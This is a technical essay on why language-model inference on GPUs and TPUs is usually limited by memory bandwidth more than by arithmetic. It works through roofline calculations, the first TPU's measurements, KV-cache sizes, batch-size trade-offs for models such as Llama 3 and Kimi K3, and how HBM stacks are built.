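In a 16-bit format, b is 2 and the intensity is n ÷ 3. For n = 8,192 that is about 2,700 FLOPs per byte, nine times the H100's ridge point. The intensity equals the ridge point at n ≈ 890, so smaller square multiplications are memory-bound on an H100 if their data starts in HBM. The intensity grows with n because the arithmetic grows with the cube of n and the data only with the square. The formula assumes that each number crosses the memory interface once. Matrices too large for SRAM come close to that only if they are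 carefully divided into blocks.

Running a language model often involves a different shape: a large weight matrix and a small batch of inputs. Suppose the matrix has m rows and n columns, and the chip applies it to B vectors, each a list of n numbers. The job takes 2mnB FLOPs. If B is much smaller than m and n, nearly all the data is weights, mn of them, and the intensity is

2mnB ÷ (mn × bytes per weight) = 2B ÷ bytes per weight

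Arithmetic intensity depends only on how many vectors share each weight and how many bytes the weight takes up. The size of the matrix cancels out, so a bigger model does not have a higher intensity at the same batch size.

With one vector and 16-bit weights, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for every two bytes it reads, so the intensity is 2 ÷ 2 = 1 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, an H100 can deliver at most 3.35 TFLOPS, about 0.3% of its peak, and better arithmetic software cannot raise this limit. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, reading the 34 MB from HBM takes 10 microseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.03 microseconds at peak speed.

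Storing the weights at 8 bits halves the time needed to read them, which doubles the speed. But the H100's 8-bit peak is also twice as high, so the chip still runs at 0.3% of peak.

To reach the ridge point, the batch has to be large enough that

B = ridge point × bytes per weight ÷ 2

On the H100, this gives about 295 vectors at 16 or 8 bits. Rubin needs 208 vectors at 16 bits but 456 at 8 or 4 bits. For the MI455X, the corresponding figures are 215 and about 430. Both new chips gained more arithmetic than bandwidth in the small formats, so they need bigger batches than the H100 to use the added arithmetic. These thresholds are slightly low because they leave out the memory traffic for reading inputs and writing outputs. With an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix at 16 bits, counting that traffic raises the H100's threshold from 295 to about 318.

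The formulas also show how much faster a new chip can make a given job. Rubin's dense 8-bit peak is 8.8 times the H100's. A large 8-bit matrix multiplication might speed up by about that much, if both chips reach the same share of their peaks. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector can speed up by at most the ratio of the memory bandwidths, about 5.7.

### The memory wall and the origin of the roofline

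Computer designers had this problem long before AI accelerators. *STREAM Benchmark Author McCalpin Traces System Balance Trends* (Trader, 2016) reports that it was already clear in 1991 that peak arithmetic rate was an inadequate measure for many applications. That year, John McCalpin introduced STREAM, a benchmark for memory bandwidth.

Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, gave the best-known form of the argument. A processor finds most of its data in a cache on the chip and has to fetch the rest from DRAM, the denser and slower kind of memory that HBM is also made of. If p is the share it finds in the cache, then

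average access time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × DRAM time

Caches were getting faster along with processors, but DRAM was improving far more slowly, so DRAM access time would eventually dominate the average access time, however small the cache miss rate. Wulf and McKee assumed that a program refers to memory once every five instructions. Once an average access takes longer than executing five instructions, a faster processor no longer shortens the run. Starting from a 1% miss rate and a DRAM access of four processor cycles, they calculated that, at the growth rates of the time, the average access would take 1.5 cycles in 2000, 8 in 2005 and 99 in 2010.

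Wulf and McKee called their own prediction "probably wrong too", since every earlier forecast of this kind had failed. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* objects mainly to their assumption of a fixed cache miss rate. That objection is weaker for a large language model generating text, because almost all of its weights come from off-chip memory on every pass. Wulf and McKee also wrote about latency rather than bandwidth. A chip can largely hide latency by requesting data early, but this does not help once the memory interface is full.

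The roofline model accounts for memory bandwidth. Berkeley Lab's *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts* traces it to work published in 2006 by Samuel Williams, then a student at Berkeley, who wanted to estimate how IBM's Cell processor would perform on scientific programs before he could get one. The article credits the name to his thesis adviser, David Patterson.

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, tested the model on four computers and four scientific calculations. One calculation multiplied a vector by a matrix consisting mostly of zeros, which takes at most 0.25 FLOPs per byte. The results, in billions of FLOPS (GFLOPS), were nearly the reverse of the order of the peaks:

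| Computer | Peak (GFLOPS) | Measured (GFLOPS) | Memory traffic (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon | 75 | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| AMD Opteron X4 | 74 | 4.2 | 16.8 |
| Sun UltraSPARC T2+ | 19 | 7.3 | 29.1 |
| IBM Cell | 29 | 11.8 | 47.1 |

The measured speeds are exactly proportional to the memory traffic, at a quarter of a FLOP per byte. Across all sixteen combinations of computer and calculation, the median intensity was 0.60 FLOPs per byte, below the ridge points of both the Xeon (6.7) and the Opteron (4.4).

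Williams and colleagues also compared two AMD chips that used the same socket and memory channels. The four-core Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate of the two-core X2, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOPs per byte. Because the X4 added arithmetic but not bandwidth, a program below 1.0 FLOPs per byte had almost nothing to gain from it.

### Google's first TPU

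Google installed its first TPU in its data centres in 2015 to run trained models. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) applied the roofline to it in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, using Google's production programs. Hardware counters on the chip also showed what the matrix unit was doing when it was not multiplying.

The chip has a single grid of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulators running at 700 MHz:

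65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

The operations are on 8-bit whole numbers, not floating-point numbers, so the unit is TOPS (trillions of operations per second) instead of TFLOPS. The weights came from ordinary DDR3 memory at 34 GB/s, less than the 51 GB/s of the Intel Haswell processor Google compared the chip with. Activations stayed in 24 MiB of SRAM on the chip, so Jouppi and colleagues counted only the bytes of weights when calculating intensity.

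"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" puts the chip's ridge point at 1,350 operations per byte. Dividing its peak of 92 trillion operations per second by its memory bandwidth of 34 billion bytes per second gives about 2,700, so the 1,350 figure must count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, so the chip has to use each weight 1,350 times before arithmetic becomes the limit.

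The six programs made up 95% of the work on Google's TPUs in July 2016. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of plain weight matrices. Two were LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences such as sentences. The other two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same weights at many positions in an image and so reuse them far more. In the table, the ceiling is the smaller of 92 TOPS and 2 × uses per weight × 34 GB/s.

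| Program | Uses per weight | Ceiling (TOPS) | Measured (TOPS) | Cycles spent multiplying | Cycles stalled for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 12.7% | 53.9% |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 10.6% | 44.2% |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 8.2% | 58.1% |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 10.5% | 62.1% |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 | 46.2% | 28.1% |

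The six programs averaged 21.4 TOPS, or 23% of the peak, but CNN0 raised that mean considerably. The other five averaged 8.5 TOPS, and the two CNNs together made up only 5% of the workload.

For three of the four MLPs and LSTMs, the simple formula comes within about 15% of the measured speed. The counters support the explanation, showing that in these four programs the matrix unit spent 44 to 62% of its cycles waiting for weights from memory. It spent another 13 to 17% shifting weights into the grid, and only 8 to 13% multiplying. In most of the remaining cycles, the unit was idle for other reasons, such as waiting for the previous layer's results or for input from the host computer. The chip overlaps these steps, so the counters cannot separate them exactly. The counter readings also come from different measurements than the TOPS figures and do not match them perfectly. For example, CNN0's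 counters imply about 72 TOPS, not 86.

LSTM1 reached only 43% of its ceiling. Its 600 by 600 matrices do not divide evenly into blocks of 256 by 256, so each one needs nine blocks. Those blocks hold 590,000 values, of which 360,000 are real weights and the rest padding. This matches the counters, which show about 40% of the grid holding no useful weights during LSTM1's active cycles. The chip seems to have used scarce bandwidth to load the padding.

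CNN1 is the clearest failure of the simple test. Its intensity of 1,750 is above the ridge point, but the program ran at 15% of the peak. Some of its layers are too narrow to fill the grid, so about half the grid held useful weights on active cycles. The program also waits for memory because four of its 89 layers are ordinary weight matrices that use each weight only 32 times, which limits those layers to 2.2 TOPS. The chip spends about 35% of its cycles waiting for their weights, but the average intensity for the whole program hides this. A program whose parts have very different intensities needs a separate test for each part.

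A larger batch would have raised the intensity of the MLPs and LSTMs, but it would have made responses too slow for Google's users. The developers of MLP0 required 99% of requests to finish within 7 milliseconds. With a batch of 200, the TPU met that limit and handled 225,000 requests per second. With a batch of 250, it handled 280,000, but the response time rose to 10 milliseconds. A batch of 1,350, the size needed to reach the TPU's peak, would have taken far too long. Some people at Google had expected in 2014 that batches would be that large.

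The TPU was fast despite its low utilisation. Weighted by how much Google used each program, it was 29 times as fast as the Haswell processor and 15 times as fast as one of the two processors on Nvidia's K80 card. Jouppi and colleagues concluded that using a small fraction of a very large, cheap arithmetic capacity can still get a lot of work done. But peak performance was a poor guide to how much faster the TPU was. Its peak of 92 TOPS was 33 times that of the K80 processor, while its measured speed ranged from equal to that processor's on LSTM1 to 60 times as fast on MLP1.

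### Redesigning the TPU on paper

Jouppi and colleagues then built a performance model of the chip and used it to try out other designs. The model differed from the hardware counters by 8% on average. In the model, quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the programs three times as fast on average. Quadrupling the clock speed made the CNNs about twice as fast but barely sped up the MLPs and LSTMs.

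A larger matrix unit would have slightly reduced performance, even though a 512 by 512 grid at the same clock would have had a peak of 367 TOPS, four times the real chip's. The 256-wide grid covers LSTM1's 600 × 600 matrix in nine blocks and takes 18 microseconds. The 512-wide grid needs only four blocks, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. These times are close to the time needed to read the blocks from memory at 34 GB/s, and the four large blocks contain nearly twice as many bytes as the nine small ones because they include more padding.

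The redesign they chose kept the arithmetic unchanged and replaced the DDR3 memory with GDDR5, the graphics memory used in the K80. Slides for the conference talk *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) list the new bandwidth as 180 GB/s, more than five times the old bandwidth. The ridge point fell from 1,350 to about 250. MLP0, with 200 uses per weight, would still have been memory-bound, but its ceiling would have risen from 13.6 to 72 TOPS.

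In the model, the new memory made the six programs 2.6 times as fast by geometric mean, or 3.9 times when weighted by use. Including the time the TPU spends exchanging data with its host computer reduced these gains to 1.9 and 3.2 times. Also raising the clock speed by 50% left the weighted gain unchanged, so the researchers dropped the idea. The extra memory channels would have made the die about 10% larger, though a smaller on-chip buffer could have offset the increase. The power budget of a four-TPU server would have risen from 861 to about 900 watts. The peak would have stayed at 92 TOPS, so a buyer comparing peak figures would not have noticed the improvement.

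The redesign was a simulation, and the programs were much smaller than today's language models, with at most 100 million weights. The measured stalls are stronger evidence than the projected gains, but the projections follow from the stalls, because a matrix unit that spends most of its time waiting for weights gains little from a higher clock speed or more multipliers.

### What the test assumes

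The roofline formula assumes that the chip overlaps arithmetic and data movement perfectly. With no overlap, a job would take the sum of the arithmetic time and the data-movement time instead of the larger of the two. The loss is greatest at the ridge point, where the two times are equal and a job might reach anywhere from half the peak to all of it, depending on the overlap. Far from the ridge point, overlap matters much less. An H100 multiplying 8,192 × 8,192 matrices with no overlap would still reach about 90% of its peak if nothing else slowed it down.

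The formula also assumes a single level of memory. A job whose data is already on the chip can run above the HBM ceiling, and a job that needs little HBM traffic can still be limited by on-chip bandwidth. Williams and colleagues handle this by drawing the same graph using the cache's bandwidth and traffic. The H100's L2 cache has published bandwidth figures of 8 to 12 TB/s, which give a ridge point of roughly 80 to 125 FLOPs per byte of L2 traffic. For shared memory, at 31 TB/s, the ridge point is about 32 FLOPs per byte.

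The formula doesn't include fixed delays either, such as the time it takes to start each job on the GPU. These delays matter most for small jobs like the 10-microsecond multiplication by a single vector. Slides from Berkeley Lab list other factors a fuller model could include, such as transfers from the host computer and network latency. Leaving these factors out keeps the roofline simple, but it makes the ceiling too high for any job whose speed depends on them.

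Even the two numbers the roofline test uses, peak FLOPS and memory bandwidth, are often optimistic. For the Opteron X4, Williams and colleagues used the 16.6 GB/s of bandwidth they could sustain in tests instead of the 21.2 GB/s listed for the memory chips. They also drew lower ceilings for programs that lacked particular optimisations. On the Opteron X2, which had a peak of 17.6 GFLOPS, a program with an uneven mix of additions and multiplications could reach only 8.8. If it also didn't use the chip's parallel instructions, it could reach only 2.2. Without the right memory optimisations, bandwidth fell from 15 GB/s to as little as 2.7.

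The same correction applies to the H100. Large 16-bit matrix multiplications reached about 720 TFLOPS in the SemiAnalysis benchmark, compared with the specified peak of 989. With 720 as the flat part of the roof and the listed 3.35 TB/s for the slope, the ridge point falls from 295 to 215 FLOPs per byte. A job at 250 FLOPs per byte is memory-bound according to the specification sheet, but in practice the Tensor Cores would probably limit it first. The correction makes no difference for a single vector at 1 FLOP per byte, because the ceiling is 3.35 TFLOPS with either peak.

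## Predicting how fast a language model generates text

In each pass, a language model multiplies every weight matrix by one vector per token. By the roofline test, an H100 switches from memory-bound to compute-bound at about 295 vectors per pass. Prefill usually exceeds that number, but decode has only one vector per user, and a group of chips often serves far fewer than 295 users at a time.

### Prefill and decode on the same chips

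Finn, in *How fast can an LLM go?*, works through both phases for Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights on two H100s. Together the chips have an 8-bit peak of 3.96 PFLOPS and 6.7 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A prompt of 1,024 tokens takes

2 × 1,024 × 69.3 billion ≈ 142 trillion FLOPs

in the weight matrices and about 3 trillion more in attention. At peak speed, that is 36.6 milliseconds of arithmetic. Reading the 69.3 GB of weights takes only 10.3 milliseconds, so this prefill is compute-bound. A prompt of fewer than about 300 tokens would be memory-bound on its own, but several short prompts can share a pass.

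In a decode step for a single user, the two chips read the same 69.3 GB to do 139 billion FLOPs. The reading still takes 10.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.035. The Tensor Cores could do the arithmetic for nearly 300 users in the time it takes to read the weights.

Each step also reads the KV cache of every request in the batch, which gives a lower bound on the time of one decode step:

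time per step ≥ (weight bytes read + batch size × KV-cache bytes per request) ÷ total memory bandwidth

Each user receives one token per step, so one user's speed is at most 1 ÷ time, and total output is at most batch size ÷ time. Total memory bandwidth is the sum of the bandwidths of all the chips that share the model. Using this sum assumes every chip holds an equal share of the data and reads it at the listed rate.

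*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA Research, uses the same expression for memory time. It takes the larger of memory time and arithmetic time, then adds the delays from synchronising the chips.

### How large the KV cache is

For each token, each layer stores one key and one value for every KV head. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs side by side. The size of one request's cache is therefore

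2 × layers × KV heads × head size × context length × bytes per value

where the 2 stands for the key and the value, and the context length counts both the prompt and the tokens generated so far.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128, so its KV cache holds 163,840 numbers per token, counting both keys and values. At 8 bits per number, the cache takes up 0.67 GB after 4,096 tokens and 21.5 GB after 131,072. A 16-bit cache takes up twice as much.

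The model has 64 attention heads but only 8 KV heads because it uses grouped-query attention, in which eight heads share one key and one value. If every head had its own key and value, the 131,072-token cache would take up 172 GB, more than two H100s can hold.

DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention, which stores one short vector per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values. The vector has 512 values, plus 64 that encode the token's position, and all 128 heads use it. The 61 layers together store 35,136 values per token. Storing full keys and values for 128 heads would take 57 times as many. Working from the compressed vector takes extra arithmetic, but the accelerator usually has spare arithmetic capacity during decode.

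| Model | Values stored per token | 8-bit cache after 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B without grouping | 1,310,720 | 172 GB |
| Llama 3 405B | 258,048 | 33.8 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 163,840 | 21.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35,136 | 4.6 GB |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that also compresses the cache along the length of the text. Some layers merge the entries of every few tokens into one, and each new token reads only the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and read all the merged entries. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common grouped-query design with 8 KV heads and 16-bit values. For the larger of the two V4 models, it is a tenth of the size of the cache in DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used latent attention. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) revises the method and specifies a compression ratio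 for each layer.

With selective lookup, the chip reads only part of the stored cache at each step. The decode formula uses the bytes read, while the number of users that fit in memory depends on the bytes stored. For Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, the two amounts are equal.

### Llama 3 70B, from one user to a full memory

Suppose each request has a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. The average context during decode is then 1,536 tokens, and the 8-bit cache averages 0.25 GB per request. With 64 users, the two H100s read 69.3 GB of weights and 16.1 GB of caches at each step, which takes 12.75 milliseconds.

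The table extends Finn's calculation to other batch sizes and to a single Rubin, which has 288 GB of memory and a revised bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s. All speeds are upper limits in tokens per second.

| Batch size | Two H100s: each user | Two H100s: total | One Rubin: each user | One Rubin: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 | 276 | 276 |
| 64 | 78 | 5,000 | 225 | 14,400 |
| 350 | 43 | 14,900 | 122 | 42,700 |
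| 850 | does not fit | – | 68 | 57,600 |

Going from 1 user to 64 slows generation for each user by about a fifth but raises total output 52-fold, because each reading of the weights serves all the users. At equal batch sizes, one Rubin is 2.9 times as fast as the two H100s, which matches the ratio of their memory bandwidths, although its peak 8-bit throughput is 4.4 times theirs.

Serving software can also use the idle arithmetic capacity to process prompts. While 64 users are decoding, it can add about 230 tokens of another user's prompt to the same pass before reaching the 295-token threshold. The extra tokens use weights that the chip is already reading, although they add some cache traffic.

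Real systems fall well short of these limits. Finn compared calculated performance with published benchmarks of Llama 70B on various accelerators and found that most configurations reached 20 to 50% of the calculated figure. Davies and colleagues timed an H100 multiplying a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix from Llama 3 405B by a single vector. Their model predicted 146 microseconds, but the chip took 736. They attribute much of the gap to software, including the time needed to start the job and poor prefetching of data from memory. The formula is better for comparing chips, models and batch sizes than for predicting speed to the nearest ten tokens per second.

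### The batch size at which arithmetic takes over

If weights were the only data read from memory, the critical batch size would be 295, as in the roofline test, or 456 for 8-bit computation on Rubin.

The caches change this result because each new user adds a cache to read as well as arithmetic to do. For Llama 3 70B on the two H100s, an additional user adds 0.036 milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.038 milliseconds of cache reading to each step. The 350-user batch in the table is above the threshold of 295, yet it still takes 23.5 milliseconds for reading and only about 12.6 for arithmetic. With contexts longer than about 1,500 tokens, no batch size makes this model compute-bound on an H100. On Rubin, the limit is about 950 tokens.

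Batching cannot help here because no two users have the same cache (unless their prompts begin with the same text). The amount of arithmetic per byte of cache is fixed by the design of the attention layers. Every query head does 4 FLOPs for each position in a stored key and value, and a key and value together take up two numbers per position. The arithmetic intensity of attention is therefore

2 × (attention heads ÷ KV heads) ÷ bytes per value

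For an 8-bit cache, this gives 16 FLOPs per byte for Llama 3 70B and 32 for Llama 3 405B, far below the H100's 8-bit ridge point of 591. Latent attention reaches 512 because 128 heads all use the same stored vector. Grouped-query and latent attention therefore leave fewer bytes to read and let the chip do more work with each one.

A mixture of experts needs a much larger batch. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of its 256 routed experts, so a batch of 32 tokens provides each expert with one token on average. For an expert to receive 295 tokens, the batch has to be

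295 × 256 ÷ 8 ≈ 9,400

In general, the critical batch size for the expert weights is the dense figure multiplied by the ratio of total to active experts, and that ratio is 32 here. The multiplier for the whole model is smaller because every token uses the attention weights and the shared expert.

A service handling 9,400 simultaneous requests to DeepSeek-V3 also has to store their caches, which take up about 1.4 TB at 8 bits if each request has 4,096 tokens. Together with the weights, they fill 26 H100s. At 131,072 tokens per request, the caches alone would take up 43 TB.

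### Kimi K3, a mixture of experts from 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. In 92 of its 93 layers, each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, according to the model's documentation, *Kimi K3*.

The routed experts' weights take up 4 bits each, plus one scale factor for every 32 weights. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* notes that the attention layers and shared experts don't use the 4-bit format. Based on the listed dimensions, each expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or 33 million weights in total. All the routed experts together have 2.72 trillion weights and take up about 1,450 GB. The other weights, about 55 billion, take up another 110 GB if they are stored in 16 bits each.

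For one user, the chips read all of the 55 billion and 16 experts per layer:

110 GB + 26 GB ≈ 137 GB

Each step moves less than a tenth of the model's bytes. The 16-bit weights account for four fifths of the bytes moved but are only about half of the weights in use.

The cache is small for such a large model. Only 24 layers use latent attention, and each stores 576 values per token. The other 69 use a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a list that grows with the text. The growing part of the cache takes 28 KB per token at 16 bits per value, a twelfth of the figure for Llama 3 70B. If each head's summary is a table of 128 by 128 values, the summaries add about 0.2 GB per request, which brings the total to about 1.1 GB after 32,768 tokens.

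Holding the weights takes at least 20 H100s or 6 Rubins. The table is for 32 H100s (2.56 TB of memory, 107 TB/s of bandwidth) and 8 Rubins (2.3 TB, 154 TB/s). The speeds are again upper limits in tokens per second, and they assume the model picks experts at random, so it sometimes picks the same expert for different users.

| Batch size | Experts read | Data per step | 32 H100s: each user | 32 H100s: total | 8 Rubins: each user | 8 Rubins: total |
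|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 138 GB | 780 | 780 | 1,110 | 1,110 |
| 32 | 44% | 780 GB | 137 | 4,400 | 197 | 6,300 |
| 512 | all | 2,130 GB | 50 | 25,700 | 72 | 36,900 |

Batching the first 32 users helps a mixture-of-experts model much less than it would help a dense model. Total output rises only about sixfold, and each user's speed falls by a similar factor, because most new users need experts that nobody else is using, so the accelerator has to read more weights from memory. Once the batch is large enough to use every expert, each additional user adds only their own cache to the data read.

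The single-user figures are the least realistic. At 1,110 tokens per second, each of the 93 layers has about 10 microseconds to run, and even short delays in synchronising the chips would take up much of that time. The 16 experts that a single token uses may also be stored on only a few of the chips, leaving the bandwidth of the others unused.

Even with 512 users, the work is memory-bound, because reading the data takes 13.9 milliseconds on the Rubins and the arithmetic would take only about 5 at peak speed. The critical batch size for Kimi K3's experts is much larger than 512. Kimi K3 multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations, which *DeepSeek-V4* notes is no faster on existing chips than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. With Rubin's 8-bit ridge point of 911 and 0.53 bytes per weight, including scale factors, each expert needs about 240 tokens to reach the point where arithmetic takes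 as long as reading its weights. Each token uses only 16 of the 896 experts, so the full batch must be 56 times larger, or around 13,600 tokens.

Eight Rubins have room for only about 660 requests at 32,768 tokens each, or 25 at the model's maximum of about a million. Adding chips to the group increases this capacity more than proportionally, because the weights need to be stored only once and nearly all the added memory can hold caches. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 accelerators.

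### Speed for one user or output for many

An operator has to choose a point between the top and bottom rows of these tables. Small batches give each user a fast answer but raise the chip cost per token, while large batches lower that cost but slow each answer. Finn, in *Inference Arithmetic*, notes that a service with people waiting cannot raise its batch size freely, because each added user makes the others wait longer. A service that promises results within hours can let requests accumulate. Finn works for a company that sells this second kind of service, but the reasoning follows directly from the formula.

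The operator can increase the batch size only until the weights and caches fill the HBM. At that point, a chip running a dense model reads its entire memory once per step, so the step time is capacity ÷ bandwidth. For the H100, this is 80 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 24 milliseconds, or about 42 tokens per second for each user. For Rubin, it is 15 milliseconds, or 67 tokens per second.

The blog post *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) treats the time a chip takes to read all of its HBM once as the natural step time, and puts it at around 20 milliseconds over many generations of HBM. A longer step brings no benefit, because the chip would just read the same data again for the same token. The post estimates an economical batch at about 2,000 requests for a rack of Rubins, which comes to 128,000 tokens per second.

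Davies and colleagues found the same limit in simulations. Their baseline chip has 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, so reading all of its memory once also takes 24 milliseconds. They filled groups of 8, 32 and 128 such chips with as many 128,000-token requests as would fit. For all three models they studied, each user received 41 to 43 tokens per second.

Longer contexts reduce the total output without changing each user's speed. Two H100s can hold about 350 of the short Llama 3 70B requests, but only four with 131,072 tokens each. Each user gets about 43 tokens per second in both cases, while the total falls from 14,900 tokens per second to about 170.

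To answer faster, a service has to leave memory unused or spread the model over more chips. NVIDIA reports more than 150 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, on a rack of 72 GPUs from the generation before Rubin. That speed allows less than 7 milliseconds per step.

### Arithmetic intensity in the NVIDIA Research study

Davies and colleagues calculated the arithmetic intensity of decode for three models, with every weight, activation and cached value in 8 bits. The table shows their results for 32 users, in FLOPs per byte.

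| Context length | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 59.26 | 62.83 | 7.74 |
| 8K | 44.87 | 58.97 | 13.09 |
| 32K | 29.49 | 50.87 | 30.59 |
| 128K | 20.31 | 40.57 | 89.83 |

If the chip read only the weights of a dense model, 32 users would give an intensity of 64. Both Llama models start just below that. As the context grows, the caches make up more of the traffic, and the intensity falls toward the fixed values for attention, 16 and 32. DeepSeek-V3 starts far lower because each expert processes only about one token, but its intensity rises toward 512 as the context grows.

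For 32 users with 128K contexts, the study's main text gives intensities of 41.56 for Llama 3 405B and 89.83 for DeepSeek-V3. The study's table lists a slightly different figure for Llama 3 405B, 40.57. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is not typical of that model, because its intensity with short contexts is lower than that of either Llama model.

Given the H100's 8-bit ridge point, an arithmetic intensity of 41.56 would allow at most 7% of peak FLOPS, and 89.83 would allow at most 15%. The limits are 5% and 10% on Rubin, which has a higher ridge point. The researchers found that with small batches, the matrix units were in use at most 1% of the time, even in hypothetical designs that keep the whole model in SRAM.

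For DeepSeek-V3, the study assumes that the chips read every expert at every step, however small the batch. With random routing, a batch of 32 tokens would leave about a third of the experts unused, so the true intensity at short contexts should be somewhat higher. The assumption matters far more for a single user. The study gives DeepSeek-V3 at most 52 tokens per second on eight chips, which is roughly how many times per second they could read the whole model, although each token needs only 8 of the 256 experts.

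The study also found that decode can become compute-bound, as it did for DeepSeek-V3 with large batches and short contexts on all three designs that used DRAM. The model's small cache lets many requests fit into memory. On 128 of the baseline chips, the largest batch of 4K contexts produced 1.5 million tokens per second in total, or 17 per user. That implies nearly 90,000 simultaneous users, far above the critical batch size of 9,400. Memory bandwidth would have allowed each user about 42 tokens per second even if every step read the whole memory, so it was not limiting the speed.

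Few services would run that way, because 17 tokens per second is slow and filling a batch of 90,000 takes enormous demand for one model. But the result shows that decode is memory-bound only under certain conditions, which a compact cache can remove.

### The H100 and H200 as a natural experiment

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth and 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, according to The Next Platform's *The First AI Benchmarks Pitting AMD Against Nvidia*. If peak FLOPS determined text generation speed, the two chips would be about equally fast.

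On its product page, NVIDIA puts the H200 at 1.9 times the H100's speed on Llama 2 70B and 1.6 times on GPT-3 175B. Both gains are larger than the increase in bandwidth, so bandwidth cannot account for all of the difference. The rest comes from larger batches, because the H200 has room in memory for more users at once. According to the footnotes, the H100 ran a batch of 8 in the Llama test and the H200 a batch of 32. In the GPT-3 test, eight H100s ran a batch of 64 and eight H200s a batch of 128.

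The decode formula can roughly separate the two effects. Each Llama request had a prompt of about 2,000 tokens and an answer of 128. A single H100 can hold this model only at 8 bits per weight or fewer, and at 8 bits about 10 GB is left for caches. Suppose both chips used 8 bits and ran prefill at 65% of their 8-bit peak, the share the H100 reached in large matrix multiplications. One prefill then takes 0.22 seconds on either chip.

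| | Batch size | Prefill | Decode | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 | 1.8 s | 2.7 s | 1.8 |
| H100 with the H200's bandwidth | 8 | 1.8 s | 1.9 s | 2.2 |
| H100 with the H200's capacity | 32 | 7.0 s | 3.1 s | 3.2 |
| H200 | 32 | 7.0 s | 2.1 s | 3.5 |

The estimate for the real H200 is just under twice the H100's throughput, close to the reported 1.9 times. Faster memory alone would have raised throughput by about 23%, and larger memory alone by about 78%. Most of the gain in this test therefore comes from capacity, which lets four times as many users share each reading of the weights. Prefill takes up about three quarters of the time on the H200, so adding more bandwidth would not have helped much.

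Gains on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, are smaller. NVIDIA reported that the H200 ran Llama 2 70B up to 28% faster than the H100 at the same 700-watt power limit. Again two things had changed, because the H200's larger memory meant the model didn't have to be split between GPUs. Raising the power limit to 1,000 watts increased the gain to 43–45%. NVIDIA said the job had become compute-bound on the H200, which is consistent with the gain from extra power. In the next round of the benchmark, The Next Platform put the H200's advantage at 56%.

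## Why off-chip memory bandwidth is hard to add

Adding more and faster HBM to a processor, as Nvidia did with the H200, is difficult because extra bandwidth takes a lot of silicon and HBM is already short of space and cooling.

### How an HBM stack is built

An HBM stack has up to 16 DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the DRAM and the processor. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs) connect the dies. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists more than 20,000 TSVs for SK hynix's HBM4, in a stack 12.8 by 11 mm and 775 micrometres tall. The stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, a layer of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board.

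The bandwidth of a stack depends on how many data pins it has and how fast each one runs:

bytes per second = pins × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

HBM4 has 2,048 pins. At 8 gigabits per second each, that gives 2,048 GB/s. Ma and Patterson list the figures for each generation:

| | HBM | HBM2 | HBM2E | HBM3 | HBM3E | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
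| Pins | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Gb/s per pin | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 8 |
| GB/s per stack | 128 | 307 | 461 | 819 | 1,254 | 2,048 |
| Nvidia GPU | – | V100 | A100 | H100 | B100 | Rubin |
| Stacks per GPU | – | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

HBM has more bandwidth than ordinary memory because it has more data pins. A DDR5 module, the kind that plugs into a server or PC, supplies 51 GB/s at 6.4 Gb/s per pin. An HBM4 stack at the same pin speed supplies 1,638 GB/s, 32 times as much, because it has 2,048 data pins and the module has 64.

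The DRAM dies have to deliver data fast enough to keep those pins busy. A DRAM die stores its data in banks, blocks of cells that can work in parallel. An HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). One die of the previous generation, HBM3E, can already supply 256 GB/s, compared with about 8 GB/s for a DDR5 die.

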